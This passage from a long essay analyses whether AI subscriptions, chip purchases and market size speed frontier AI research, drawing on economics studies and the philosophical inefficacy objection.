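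However, doing the same work on private chips might tie up more hardware. The business has to pay for its five H100s at night even if nobody is working, whereas Anthropic can use the same chips for many customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists growing use of the Chinese open model families GLM and Kimi among the reasons that chips became scarce and rents rose about 40%.

Paying an open model's developer can help fund its next model. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, sells access to its models and trains new ones. It has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying Moonshot supports frontier development only if the company is trying to overtake the best existing models. Even people who use Kimi without paying Moonshot can help it a little, because a popular model makes it easier to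 attract investors and paying customers.

A safety group could fund its research by renting chips, running an open-weight model on them and selling subscriptions. Most of the subscribers' money would not reach frontier developers, but the group would still compete with them for chips.

### Buying chips to leave them idle

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous want to slow it by limiting computing power. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a forum post whose author thinks AI progress seems bad, discusses what would happen if production fell by 95% for a few years. That would require governments or a few large companies to agree. A rich opponent of AI might instead consider buying chips and locking them away.

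Renting the equivalent of a tenth of 2025's chip production would cost about $32 billion a year at October 2026 prices, even if the extra demand didn't raise them. If we use the elasticities from the safety group example and assume that supply responds slowly, frontier developers would lose about 121,000 chips, or 2% of their computing power. If they gave up chips as readily as everyone else, they would lose 8%. Universities, hospitals, start-ups and other customers who can't pay as much would give up most of the chips.

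Manufacturers would also respond by making more. Suppose they would otherwise make 10 million chips a year, and someone buys a million every year and never uses them. If the elasticity of supply rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 2 as factories expand, the first three years look like this:

| Year | Extra chips made | Chips other buyers lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,000 | 909,000 |
| 2 | 333,000 | 667,000 |
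| 3 | 667,000 | 333,000 |

If the buyer stops in the fourth year, the new factories remain, so production falls only slightly at first, and everyone else gets about 580,000 more chips than if the buyer had never started. This surplus would be smaller in a fast-growing industry, because manufacturers could postpone their next factories. But the buyer would still have helped pay for factories that outlast the plan. The stored chips would also become outdated, so the buyer would have to keep buying new ones.

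The plan works better if manufacturers can't expand production. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh argues that the supply of computing power responds much less to price than the supply of metals. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he didn't expect shortages to ease until 2028. Manufacturers might also refuse to build factories for a customer they expected to disappear. The buyer could then hold back most of the chips it paid for before 2028, although frontier developers would still be among the last to go without.

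Sellers could also refuse to cooperate. Nvidia already influences which customers its cloud partners serve, and it wants AI companies to keep growing because they will buy more chips. If it learned that someone was buying chips to slow down its best customers, it could sell the chips to those customers instead.

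## Whether a larger market produces more research, and of what kind

Even a company with plenty of money and chips has little commercial reason to train a better model if too few people would pay for it. Purchases are evidence of demand, so they can encourage research even at companies that receive none of the money. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, for example, is also a customer Anthropic could win.

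### When research pays for itself

Training a model, like designing a chip, has a fixed cost, so with more customers, each one has to contribute less. A company that cares only about profit goes ahead with a research project if

expected extra margin per customer × number of customers > cost of the project.

The extra margin is how much the project raises a customer's contribution margin. Its expected value accounts for the chance that the project fails.

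Suppose an AI company is considering three projects:

| Project | Cost | Expected extra margin per customer | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better coding | $1bn | $50 | 20 million |
| Cheaper inference | $0.5bn | $10 | 50 million |
| New frontier model | $10bn | $100 | 100 million |

With 60 million customers, the company does the first two projects and spends $1.5 billion. Growth to 95 million customers doesn't change its plans, but with 105 million it also does the third project and spends $11.5 billion in total.

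Companies can also choose how much to spend on a project. Call the number of customers N and research spending R, and suppose the margin per customer is k × R^a, where k is a constant and a is less than one because each extra dollar achieves less than the last. The company's profit is

N × k × R^a − R,

which is highest when R = (a × k × N)^(1/(1−a)).

Research spending can grow faster than the market even when the results of that research grow much more slowly. If a is 0.2, the exponent is 1.25, so when the market is 1% larger, the company spends 1.25% more on research, but the extra research raises the margin per customer by only 0.25%.

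Competition changes the calculation, because a new product earns money only until someone makes a better one. The economists Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), model an industry in which companies race to own the best product. If the leader earns a yearly profit π, the interest rate is r, and rivals make n breakthroughs a year on average, being the leader is worth

V = π ÷ (r + n).

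Companies keep increasing their research until V equals C, the average research cost of a breakthrough. Rearranging gives n = π ÷ C − r.

For example, suppose a breakthrough costs $1 billion, the leader makes a profit of $500 million a year and the interest rate is 10%. The industry then makes 0.4 breakthroughs a year and spends $400 million a year on research. If the market grows by 10%, the leader's annual profit rises to $550 million and annual research spending rises to $450 million. All of the extra $50 million goes to research, because companies keep starting research until it is no longer worthwhile for another to do so.

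This is an extreme case. In the model, anyone can join the race, and the leader does no research because a new product would only replace its own. In frontier AI, by contrast, few companies can afford to compete, and the leaders do much of the research themselves. Companies could therefore keep some of the extra profit instead of spending it on research.

### Evidence from medicines, vaccines and solar panels

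Companies with growing sales often do more research, but the research may have caused the growth. To test whether sales also lead to research, economists look for markets that grew for reasons unrelated to new products.

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of US baby boomers to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. They sorted medicines into 33 categories and worked out how much each age group spent on each category. As the boomers reached middle age between 1970 and 2000, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take. When a category's potential market was 1% larger, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it.

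The 4% increase in new drugs is for a 1% increase in the potential market, not in actual sales. The potential market is what sales would be if each age group kept spending the same share of its income on each category of drug. In other data, a potential market 1% larger went with actual sales about 4% higher, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. The comparison with actual sales is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because new drugs may have produced some of the extra sales.

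The timing suggests companies planned ahead. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, yet new drugs arrived at about the time their markets grew, or up to five years earlier. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responded to population changes 10 to 20 years in advance.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used drug sales in 14 countries and isolated changes in demand using national income and the number of deaths from each group of diseases. A 10% larger market led to only 2.3% more new drugs, or one more drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They estimated that making and distributing drugs cost about half of revenue. The remaining $1.25 billion is slightly more than accounting estimates of the cost of developing a drug, which were $0.8 billion to $1 billion,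 so the condition for profitable research roughly held.

Drug research may respond weakly to a larger market because new drugs compete with one another, which lowers margins, and because companies pursue the most promising ideas first. Both reasons could apply to AI.

However, research spending could have risen by more than the number of new drugs. Dubois and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a 1% increase in drug prices led to 0.58% more spending on research and development. Some of that increase may have come from companies having more cash from higher margins, and some from companies expecting higher sales.

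For vaccines, a larger market seems to have led to more development of existing ideas but not more basic research. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three US policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. The government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, Medicare began covering flu vaccination, and a public fund protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. New clinical trials of vaccines against these diseases rose 2.5-fold relative to trials of vaccines for other diseases, starting about a year after each policy. Finkelstein found no effect on new animal trials or patents, though her data on these early stages were worse.

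The increase in trials also looks smaller when measured in money, since an extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to only 6 cents of extra investment. For most of the diseases, Finkelstein thinks the new research was socially wasteful, because companies were only trying to take sales from each other. If AI companies respond similarly, more customers would lead to more models built with known methods before they led to new methods.

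In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2023) modelled how solar panel makers compete and decide when to invest. Government subsidies for people who bought panels gave manufacturers a reason to cut production costs. In the model, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015 without the subsidies if manufacturing costs had still fallen as fast, and 78% less if the research that the subsidies encouraged had also been lost.

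The 78% is much less certain. Gerarden models only one kind of progress, increases in the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. To get 78%, he assumes that subsidies sped up all other cost reductions in the same proportion, which he calls "somewhat speculative". If he counts only the progress he modelled, including research increases the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies by just 4%.

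In his model, German subsidies also encouraged research that led to more solar capacity in other countries, which accounted for 86% of the extra capacity due to that research. Similarly, when a customer's payments encourage the development of a better AI model, everyone else who uses that model benefits too.

### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much frontier AI research responds to the size of its market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how customers respond to the price of AI models, not how research responds to sales. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets AI investment at the level that would be best for society as a whole rather than estimating how companies respond to sales. It includes an optional adjustment because companies capture only part of the benefit of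 their research.

Applying figures from other industries to Anthropic gives a wide range of estimates. If its research spending grows in proportion to sales, an extra dollar of revenue eventually adds about 60 cents of research, the average it spent per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it responds as drug companies did to higher prices, the figure is 0.58 × 60, or about 35 cents. The vaccine study's result would imply 6 cents. These amounts already include research that companies pay for from margins or investors' money, so they shouldn't be added to the earlier estimates.

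Research may respond less to market size in AI. Frontier research started without much revenue, funded by donors and investors who were paying for systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations, and investors were still paying for nearly all of Anthropic's research computing in early 2025.

Anthropic's plans still depend on such systems. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep doing research through a year of disappointing sales.

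Rivalry can have a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier developers as racing for the largest possible share of a growing market. If one of them cuts its research because the market is 1% smaller than expected, it could lose far more than 1% of its customers to a competitor with a better model. But the race is worth winning largely because the market is big, so rivalry isn't completely separate from market size as a cause.

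Governments also want AI for reasons unrelated to consumer demand. Beraja, Kao and colleagues find in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI. They argue that an autocrat's demand can encourage innovation in other uses of the technology too. A government that values AI for security or national power might keep paying for research even if private customers disappeared.

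The best argument that AI research depends on sales is its cost. A group of donors could pay for an AI laboratory in 2015, but neither donors nor investors are likely to cover Anthropic's commitments of almost $900 billion if the company had no customers. The fact that early AI research started without sales doesn't show that it could continue that way at today's scale.

Moreover, the early investors were betting on future sales, much as drug companies responded to demand they expected more than a decade later. A subscription today matters for this kind of research if it changes what companies expect to sell in several years, and one more subscriber to a product with tens of millions of them gives companies very little new information about those sales.

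A small change in demand could also make no difference because companies are already doing as much as they can. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a developer chooses how capable to make its AI, up to a limit set by current methods. If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to produce it, the developer pushes towards the limit. Once the developer reaches it, a slightly larger market increases profit but not capability, until new methods raise the limit.

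Research therefore probably responds less than proportionally to small changes in sales. Losing a large share of customers would be different, because companies could then no longer afford their current plans.

### Which research customers encourage

Customers can influence what companies research even if they don't change how much research there is. Suppose 5 million programmers would each add $200 of margin for a model that writes better code, while 50 million casual users would each add $5 for a more entertaining one. The coding model would add $1 billion and the entertaining one $250 million. If the company's researchers have time for only one, they will work on the coding model, even though ten times as many customers want the other.

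Demand for coding tools may do more for frontier development than equal demand for anything else. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing software, so a model that a bank buys for its programmers can also help an AI company build its next model. A customer who pays for better translation or friendlier conversation probably contributes less this way, though some of what researchers learn will be useful for every model.

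If better models speed up research, a small increase in research caused by customer spending can lead to a larger one. For example, if 1% more research now improves models enough to add 0.4% to later research, which in turn adds 0.16%, and so on, the total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. If each round were at least as large as the one before, the acceleration would sustain itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find from a rough calculation that these feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for that, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also point out that AI could become better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at the wider range of work that customers pay for. The paper lists figures that AI companies could measure and share to make such estimates less rough.

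Customers who want cheap AI encourage different research, because a company can serve them by training smaller models or finding ways to run a model with fewer calculations. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later version of their study, find that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Customers who care mostly about price can therefore choose open models instead.

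Lower AI prices don't necessarily make the market much larger in dollars. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. If it is 1.1, a price cut of 10% increases use by about 12% but revenue by only 1%. A company gains from efficiency mainly by spending less on each request or by taking customers from its competitors.

Efficiency research can still speed up frontier development. Companies run their models an enormous number of times while training and testing new ones, so a method that halves the cost of serving customers may also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The benefit is smaller if the method works only on small models or specialised inference chips.

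Customers want different things, and Demirer and colleagues find that no single model dominates all uses. A larger market can therefore support more specialised research. But it could also encourage companies to divide their effort among many products, which might leave fewer people working on the frontier.

A larger market may also lead to more safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider whose safety spending protects every firm that uses its AI. The provider generally spends at least as much on safety when the market is larger, for the same reason it spends more on other research: it pays once and all its customers benefit. The customers then spend less on their own safety measures, but total safety spending doesn't fall.

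In a theoretical model, even companies that worked together to maximise their joint profits would invest less in safety than would be best for companies and consumers together. Customers also have less reason to pay for research that protects people who never use the AI they are buying, or for research on dangers they think are remote.

### What users give besides money

Companies can learn from how people use their models, and if their terms allow it, they can train new models on users' conversations. Coding sessions are particularly useful because they show what the user asked for, what the model wrote, and often whether the program worked. The company can train a later model to write more code like the code that worked. Terms differ between products, and business contracts commonly rule out this use.

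Ratings help with tasks that have no clear right answer. A company can ask users which of two replies they prefer and train a second model to predict their choices. It then adjusts the main model to produce replies that the second model rates highly. This makes the product more pleasant to use but not necessarily more capable, since people may prefer a reply that flatters them to one that corrects their mistake.

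Users also find faults that the company's own testers miss. If a fault appears in one of every million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations will probably never see it. Millions of users will, between them, see it many times. If even a few report it, the company can write a test for it and check that the next model passes.

Gui and Dai mention an "AI flywheel", in which wider use produces data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The best evidence that customer data matter comes from China's facial-recognition industry. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares companies that won contracts with police and other public security agencies, some of which had many surveillance cameras and others few. Both kinds of contract brought in money, but companies that gained access to more video went on to develop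 significantly more commercial software.

The comparison separates the effect of data from the effect of having a paying customer, but it measures how many products the companies made, not whether they advanced the frontier. Government video was also much harder to get than text is for a chatbot company. A company that already has billions of conversations gains little from another ordinary one, though it may gain more from an afternoon of expert corrections to the model's work in a field where it has few examples.

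Users also provide proof of demand. When people start using a chatbot for something its developers hadn't planned, such as checking contracts or planning lessons, the company learns about a market it could build for. It learns the most from its earliest users, as Nvidia did from the researchers who first bought its chips for AI.

Free users can give a company all of these things except proof that they would pay. Someone who cancels a subscription but stays on the free tier stops contributing money and may still contribute data, ratings and error reports. By contrast, a business may pay Anthropic $10,000 a month under a contract that rules out training on its data.

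## When one purchase changes nothing, and what it does in expectation

A subscriber paying $20 a month spends $240 a year. At its run-rate revenue of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that much about every tenth of a second. Losing that subscriber would be very unlikely to change the company's plans.

Philosophers call this kind of doubt the *inefficacy objection*, and they have argued about it mostly in connection with factory-farmed chicken. Applied to a subscription, it goes like this:

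1. AI companies and their suppliers change their plans only when demand changes by a large amount.
2. One subscription is not a large amount.
3. One subscription therefore doesn't change anyone's plans.
4. A purchase that doesn't change anyone's plans has no effect on frontier development.

The first two premises are plausible, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. Suppose a company orders more chips if it gains 100,000 customers but not if it gains 99,999. If exactly 100,000 people buy one subscription each, the company places an order that it wouldn't have placed if any one of them had stayed away. The premises show only that a given subscription *probably* changes nothing.

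### A forum dispute about ChatGPT

In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) announced that he would give $480, the amount he expected to pay OpenAI over two years, to two organisations working on AI risk. He thought $20 a month was not much to a company that spent hundreds of millions on training, but it was still something.

The commenter TheoC replied that paying was "likely to be very harmful in expectation" unless the subscriber used ChatGPT directly for AI safety work. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought this was far too strong, because so many people used these products that Ladish's impact would be "negligible". TheoC answered that one more user could still matter a great deal in absolute terms, because an AI catastrophe would do so much harm. Both assumed that faster frontier development makes a catastrophe more likely.

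Nanda accepted TheoC's logic but disagreed about the size of the numbers. Who is right depends on how small a subscriber's share of the effect is.

### A small chance of a large effect

Peter Singer answered the inefficacy objection in 1980 by treating a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as equal to the certainty of saving ten. Matheny in 2002 and Alastair Norcross in 2004 made similar arguments. Norcross imagined that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who stop eating chicken. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds, so the expected effect is 25 birds, the number that person would have eaten.

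In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time shoppers have bought 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25, so the expected effect is one chicken ordered, whatever the crate size.

The same reasoning applied to the $100 million blocks of compute in the first section. Now suppose an AI company orders chips in steps of 100,000 customers and one chip can serve 200 of them, so each step is 500 chips. For one extra customer,

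expected extra chips = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 500 = 0.005.

That is one two-hundredth of a chip, exactly what the company would buy for this customer if it could order chips in fractions.

Adding suppliers doesn't change the answer either. If the chips come from a cloud company that buys 10,000 at a time, only one in 20 of the AI company's orders leads to a purchase. The expected effect is

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 20) × 10,000 = 0.005.

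Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the final total, not on who completes a step. Suppose the company reviews its orders on 1 January and has 10,034,217 customers. It would still have passed 10 million with one customer fewer, so no single customer made a difference, including the one who signed up as number 10 million. If the total is exactly 10 million, every customer made a difference, because the company would have ordered 500 fewer chips without that person. This happens at one total in every 100,000.

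Kagan adds that the 1 in 25 chance applies only to a shopper who has no special information about how many chickens others will buy. If a shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, the 67th chicken can't trigger an order, so its expected effect on the number of chickens is zero.

### When the chance is far below 1 in N

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that we usually do have special information. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but nobody who knows Richard's sales would put a buyer's chance of crossing it as high as 1 in 5,000.

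Suppose Richard's monthly sales average 15,000 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one purchase takes him past 18,000 is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect close to zero.

An AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose it orders chips whenever it passes another 100,000 customers, and a subscriber expects the total to be 10.05 million, midway between two of these thresholds. The expected effect of the subscription depends on how far off this forecast might be. The table again assumes a bell curve, and the average effect is the 0.005 chips calculated earlier.

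| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance that one customer triggers a step | Expected effect as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers | 1 in 3.4 billion | 0.003% |
| 20,000 customers | 1 in 570,000 | 18% |
| 30,000 customers | 1 in 150,000 | 66% |
| 50,000 customers | 1 in 101,000 | 99% |

A very precise forecast can mean that the subscription has almost no expected effect, as Budolfson says, but it can also raise the expected effect. If the subscriber expected exactly 10 million customers, with a standard deviation of 10,000, the chance of triggering a step would be about 1 in 25,000, and the expected effect would be four times the average. Once the standard deviation reaches half a step, the simple estimate of 1 in 100,000 is close enough.

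Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like the first row. Shops and wholesalers always have some surplus meat, which they can sell for pet food, and this surplus absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. Even if a small price change did reach the farm, he argues, it might have little effect, because ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever profit results.

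### What spare capacity does

Spare stock protects Richard's output from small changes in sales only because he almost always prints the same number of shirts. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, compare two shops. The first orders as many chickens as it expects to sell, and the second always orders a thousand more than it expects to sell. The second shop wastes far more meat, but one extra sale changes both shops' orders by the same amount.

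An AI company that keeps a fixed number of spare chips is like the second shop. If it instead keeps 20% more capacity than it expects to need, an extra customer leads it to order 1.2 times what that customer uses, so the purchase has a larger effect than it would with a fixed buffer.

Other buffers run down and need refilling. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, give the example of an egg producer who restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The threshold is then a whole warehouse of eggs, so a buyer is less likely to trigger a restock but has a larger effect if they do. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, makes the more general point that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them.

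Budolfson also argues that news of one purchase will almost certainly get lost between the shop and the farm. Isaacs and colleagues reply by imagining a supply chain in which shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers pass them on by skywriting, and each method works only 10% of the time. One purchase then has 1% of its normal expected effect, but the same is true of a million purchases, because the chain loses the same proportion of them.

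If large groups of purchases do affect production, the supply chain can't be losing nearly all the information about what people buy. Isaacs and colleagues cite evidence of this effect for chicken, an estimate that producers raise about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra chicken people buy. The figure is below one because the extra purchases raise prices, so other shoppers buy less.

### What buyers know

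Budolfson's argument works only if buyers know roughly where the thresholds are and how much other people will buy. Hedden thinks even industry experts don't know this about chicken, especially over several years. A shopper can know that buffers exist without knowing whether the next threshold is one sale away or a million.

Budolfson compares shopping with voting in an election that one candidate is sure to win. McMullen and Halteman think this is a poor comparison, because voters can learn from polls how close an election is, while shoppers have no similar way to learn how many chickens a supermarket is about to order.

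To calculate how much uncertainty is enough, Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of only 10 million. Starting from the estimate of 0.76, they find that one purchase must add at least 0.68 chickens in expectation. The calculation allows for large, irregular thresholds, because the shopper doesn't know where the total will fall among them.

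The expected effect of a purchase therefore depends on what the person calculating it knows. An employee who plans Anthropic's computing orders might know that one more subscriber this week can't affect those orders. A subscriber who knows only the figures in the newspapers should estimate something closer to the average effect. Hedden notes that learning more usually lowers the expected effect, though it would raise it enormously for the rare buyer who is exactly at a threshold.

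Philosophers have not settled whether a single purchase makes a difference. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". I think Budolfson has shown that proving a purchase matters requires knowing something about the market, but his example of a T-shirt seller is a poor model for most markets, where sales are harder to predict and producers adjust to them.

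### Harms without a sharp threshold

Julia Nefsky raised a different objection in a 2011 reply to Kagan. In one of his examples, a village's fish stock crashes if people take too many fish, so there must be one fish whose catch triggers the crash. Nefsky thinks there might be no such fish. The stock could go from healthy to failing the way a man goes bald, without any single hair making the difference.

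Kagan's hardest case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a torture machine with 1,000 switches. Each switch supposedly adds too little current for the victim to feel the change, but all 1,000 together cause terrible pain. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can report, because if we ask after each switch whether it hurts, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end. Nefsky objects that he is dismissing an ancient puzzle, the *sorites paradox*, in which similar reasoning seems to prove that adding a single grain can turn sand that isn't a heap into a heap.

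Hedden tries to avoid the paradox by asking how much it hurts instead of whether it hurts. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first. So some switches must make the pain slightly worse, even if the victim can't tell which ones.

Nefsky's objection has less force against the first part of the AI case, because a company orders a definite number of chips, such as 10,000 or 10,500. The difference between those orders is precise, even though we may never know which customers tipped the decision, and it may have depended on many chance events.

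Vagueness could matter more in a purchase's later effects. At the invented company in the first section, one lost subscriber delayed the next model by about three seconds. Suppose that model leads to a cancer treatment that saves a million lives a year. Getting the treatment three seconds sooner would save about a tenth of a life on average. It would almost always save nobody, but occasionally a small change earlier on would get the treatment to a hospital a day sooner. If people instead worry that a model will arrive before society is "ready" for it, there may be no precise moment when society becomes ready, which would make Nefsky's objection harder to answer.

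Nefsky still makes the wider criticism, and argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that anyone who bases a person's climate duties on expected effects faces a dilemma.

### How AI companies differ from chicken farms

McMullen and Halteman point out that supermarket tills record every sale and reorder stock automatically. AI companies have even better data, since their software records each subscription and request. If a forecaster rounds the total to the nearest thousand, each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the forecast by 1,000, so rounding doesn't remove the expected effect.

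A forecast based on growth can count a new customer more than once. Suppose a company has grown from 5 million customers to 10 million in a year and expects to double again, to 20 million. With one more customer today, the same method predicts about 20,000,004, an increase of four. The effect disappears the following year because, if that person is still subscribed, they add one to both years' totals. Growth then looks slightly slower, and the new forecast is almost exactly what it would have been without them. Real forecasts use better methods, but a new customer probably still affects them more than an old one does.

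AI companies order chips a year or more ahead, so a subscription mainly affects the next order, and a short subscription affects it less. Suppose a company counts its customers once a quarter to decide what to order. Someone who subscribes for one month has a one in three chance of being counted, so their expected effect is a third of a permanent subscriber's.

AI companies can hold back demand with usage limits, which chicken farms can't do. Hedden admits that his argument would fail if a producer arranged things so that demand never came near a threshold. He thinks this is unlikely for chicken, because it has many independent producers and none controls the total. But only a few companies sell frontier models, and each can tighten its limits or raise its prices when its chips are almost all in use. For the next few months, an extra subscriber may mostly cause other subscribers to reach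 their limits sooner.

Usage limits are less likely to hide demand for long, because the company can see how often people reach them. Anthropic responded to its shortage of computing power by ordering far more. Hedden's reply about cattle is similar. A rancher may keep the same herd this year even if prices change, but lower profits affect how many people invest in cattle next year.

Some producers are already making all they can. Nefsky suspects that most factory farms are like this, so if one butcher ordered slightly less, the distributor would just look for another client. McMullen and Halteman answer that the farms that respond are those barely making a profit, which close or switch to something else when prices fall. This reply is weaker for AI. Nvidia and TSMC are not close to shutting down, and neither they nor the memory makers can quickly replace a factory they decided not to build.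 The businesses most likely to respond to a small change in price are probably smaller cloud companies deciding whether to open another site.

Finally, Anthropic isn't short of money, so it may save an extra dollar instead of spending it. That dollar still has an expected effect, because the company might need it later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic has to cut research in 2029 for lack of money, and that any extra savings would then go to research. The light subscriber from the earlier example leaves Anthropic about $220 a year after costs. Ignoring interest, one year of that subscription would add $44 of research in expectation.

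### When the expected effect is near the average, below it or zero

The average over all customers can mislead here, because it depends on what would happen if everyone left. Isaacs and colleagues base their argument on a smaller group, such as the customers a company might plausibly gain or lose, and the average for that group can be very different.

The investors in the first section keep an AI company's research budget at $1.2 billion unless it loses most of its 10 million subscribers. The average effect of a subscription is $120, but one cancellation this year changes nothing. The number of subscribers is much harder to predict several years ahead. Suppose the investors withdraw if there are fewer than 4 million subscribers, and every number between 2 million and 22 million is equally likely in 2029. One subscriber that year then has a 1 in 20 million chance of preserving the $1.2 billion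 budget, so the expected effect is $60.

The expected effect of one purchase is close to the average over all customers when:

- Gaining or losing many customers would change research or capacity roughly in proportion.
- The buyer is unsure of total demand by at least half the size of the company's steps.
- The company doesn't use prices or usage limits to keep demand away from those steps.
- The buyer counts effects over several years, including those on investment.

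It is well below the average when:

- Total demand is easy to predict and probably far from any step, as with Richard's T-shirts.
- The company is already buying all the computing power it can get.
- A new customer mainly displaces other customers.
- The company has plenty of money, or would get it from investors or another business anyway.

It is zero when:

- The buyer knows that the total won't be at a step, like the shopper who buys the 67th chicken, and that the purchase won't affect anything later.
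- There is a waiting list, and the next person on it would pay the same amount and use the product in the same way.
- Someone else would make up any lost revenue exactly, however much it was.

A Claude subscription bought in late 2026 meets several conditions in the second list for its first year or so. Over the following years the first list fits better, though there is no estimate for AI research like the one for chicken. A subscriber is very unlikely to meet the conditions for an expected effect of zero.

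Money spent on something else can still reach AI companies. McMullen and Halteman discuss the argument that paying a phone bill also supports factory farms, because phone company employees eat meat. They estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. Similarly, if a restaurant spends 0.1% of its revenue on AI, a $20 meal there sends 2 cents to AI companies, a thousandth of what the subscription would have sent.

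### Too small to detect, and too small to matter

An effect can be real even when it is too small to detect, though people often treat such effects as zero. Suppose a company's monthly chip orders vary randomly by the amount needed to serve 50,000 customers, and one extra customer raises them by the amount needed to serve one. Even if nothing else changed, detecting that increase would take about 10 billion months of data, which no company will ever have.

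McMullen and Halteman compare this with taking a cup of water from a bucket. The ripples make the depth at any one point hard to measure, but the bucket still holds less water. Isaacs and colleagues add that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, so a strong feeling that a purchase can't matter isn't good evidence about its expected effect.

Whether an effect is too small to matter is a separate question. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) quotes Nefsky distinguishing an extremely small chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny one. A 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an order for 500 chips is an example of the first, and a three-second delay is an example of the second. Someone might ignore one and still care about the other, even if their expected effects are equal.

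TheoC's argument is strongest when the possible harm is very large. Suppose one year of Anthropic's revenue raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That is 8 million expected deaths. If each dollar contributes equally, a $240 subscription accounts for about 0.024 expected deaths. Most people wouldn't call that negligible. The tenth of a percentage point is invented, and someone who expects AI to save lives could use the same method to calculate a benefit.

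Nanda answered by comparing the subscription with whatever else the person could do about the same risk. If Ladish's work lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a billion each year, it saves 8 lives in expectation, about 340 times the expected deaths from the subscription. A larger catastrophe would raise both numbers in the same proportion, so the comparison doesn't depend on how bad it would be. TheoC also thought that refusing to pay might influence other people. Nanda doubted that it would persuade more than about five, and five wouldn't change his conclusion.

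However, Ladish could cancel and keep his job, so the comparison justifies paying only if ChatGPT makes him better at it. Improving his work by 1% would save another 0.08 of a life, more than three times the expected harm from the subscription. Ladish thought the tools were useful enough that people worried about AI would be at a serious disadvantage without them. Someone who shares his view of the danger but uses ChatGPT mainly for entertainment might do a little good by cancelling and lose almost nothing.

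Another commenter, peterhartree, questioned whether the decision deserved so much thought. If Ladish's time is worth $500 an hour, half an hour spent deciding costs more than a year's subscription. A third commenter replied that Ladish was thinking it through for other people as well.

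## Large buyers, switching between companies and boycotts

One subscriber paying $20 a month has almost no chance of changing an AI company's plans, but some customers pay as much as millions of subscribers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue for those months was $33.25 billion, so the five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each, or $185 million a month. Matching one of them would take more than 9 million subscribers on the $20 plan.

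More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and more than 1,900 of them had spent at least $1 million. In July, the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $11.95, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*.

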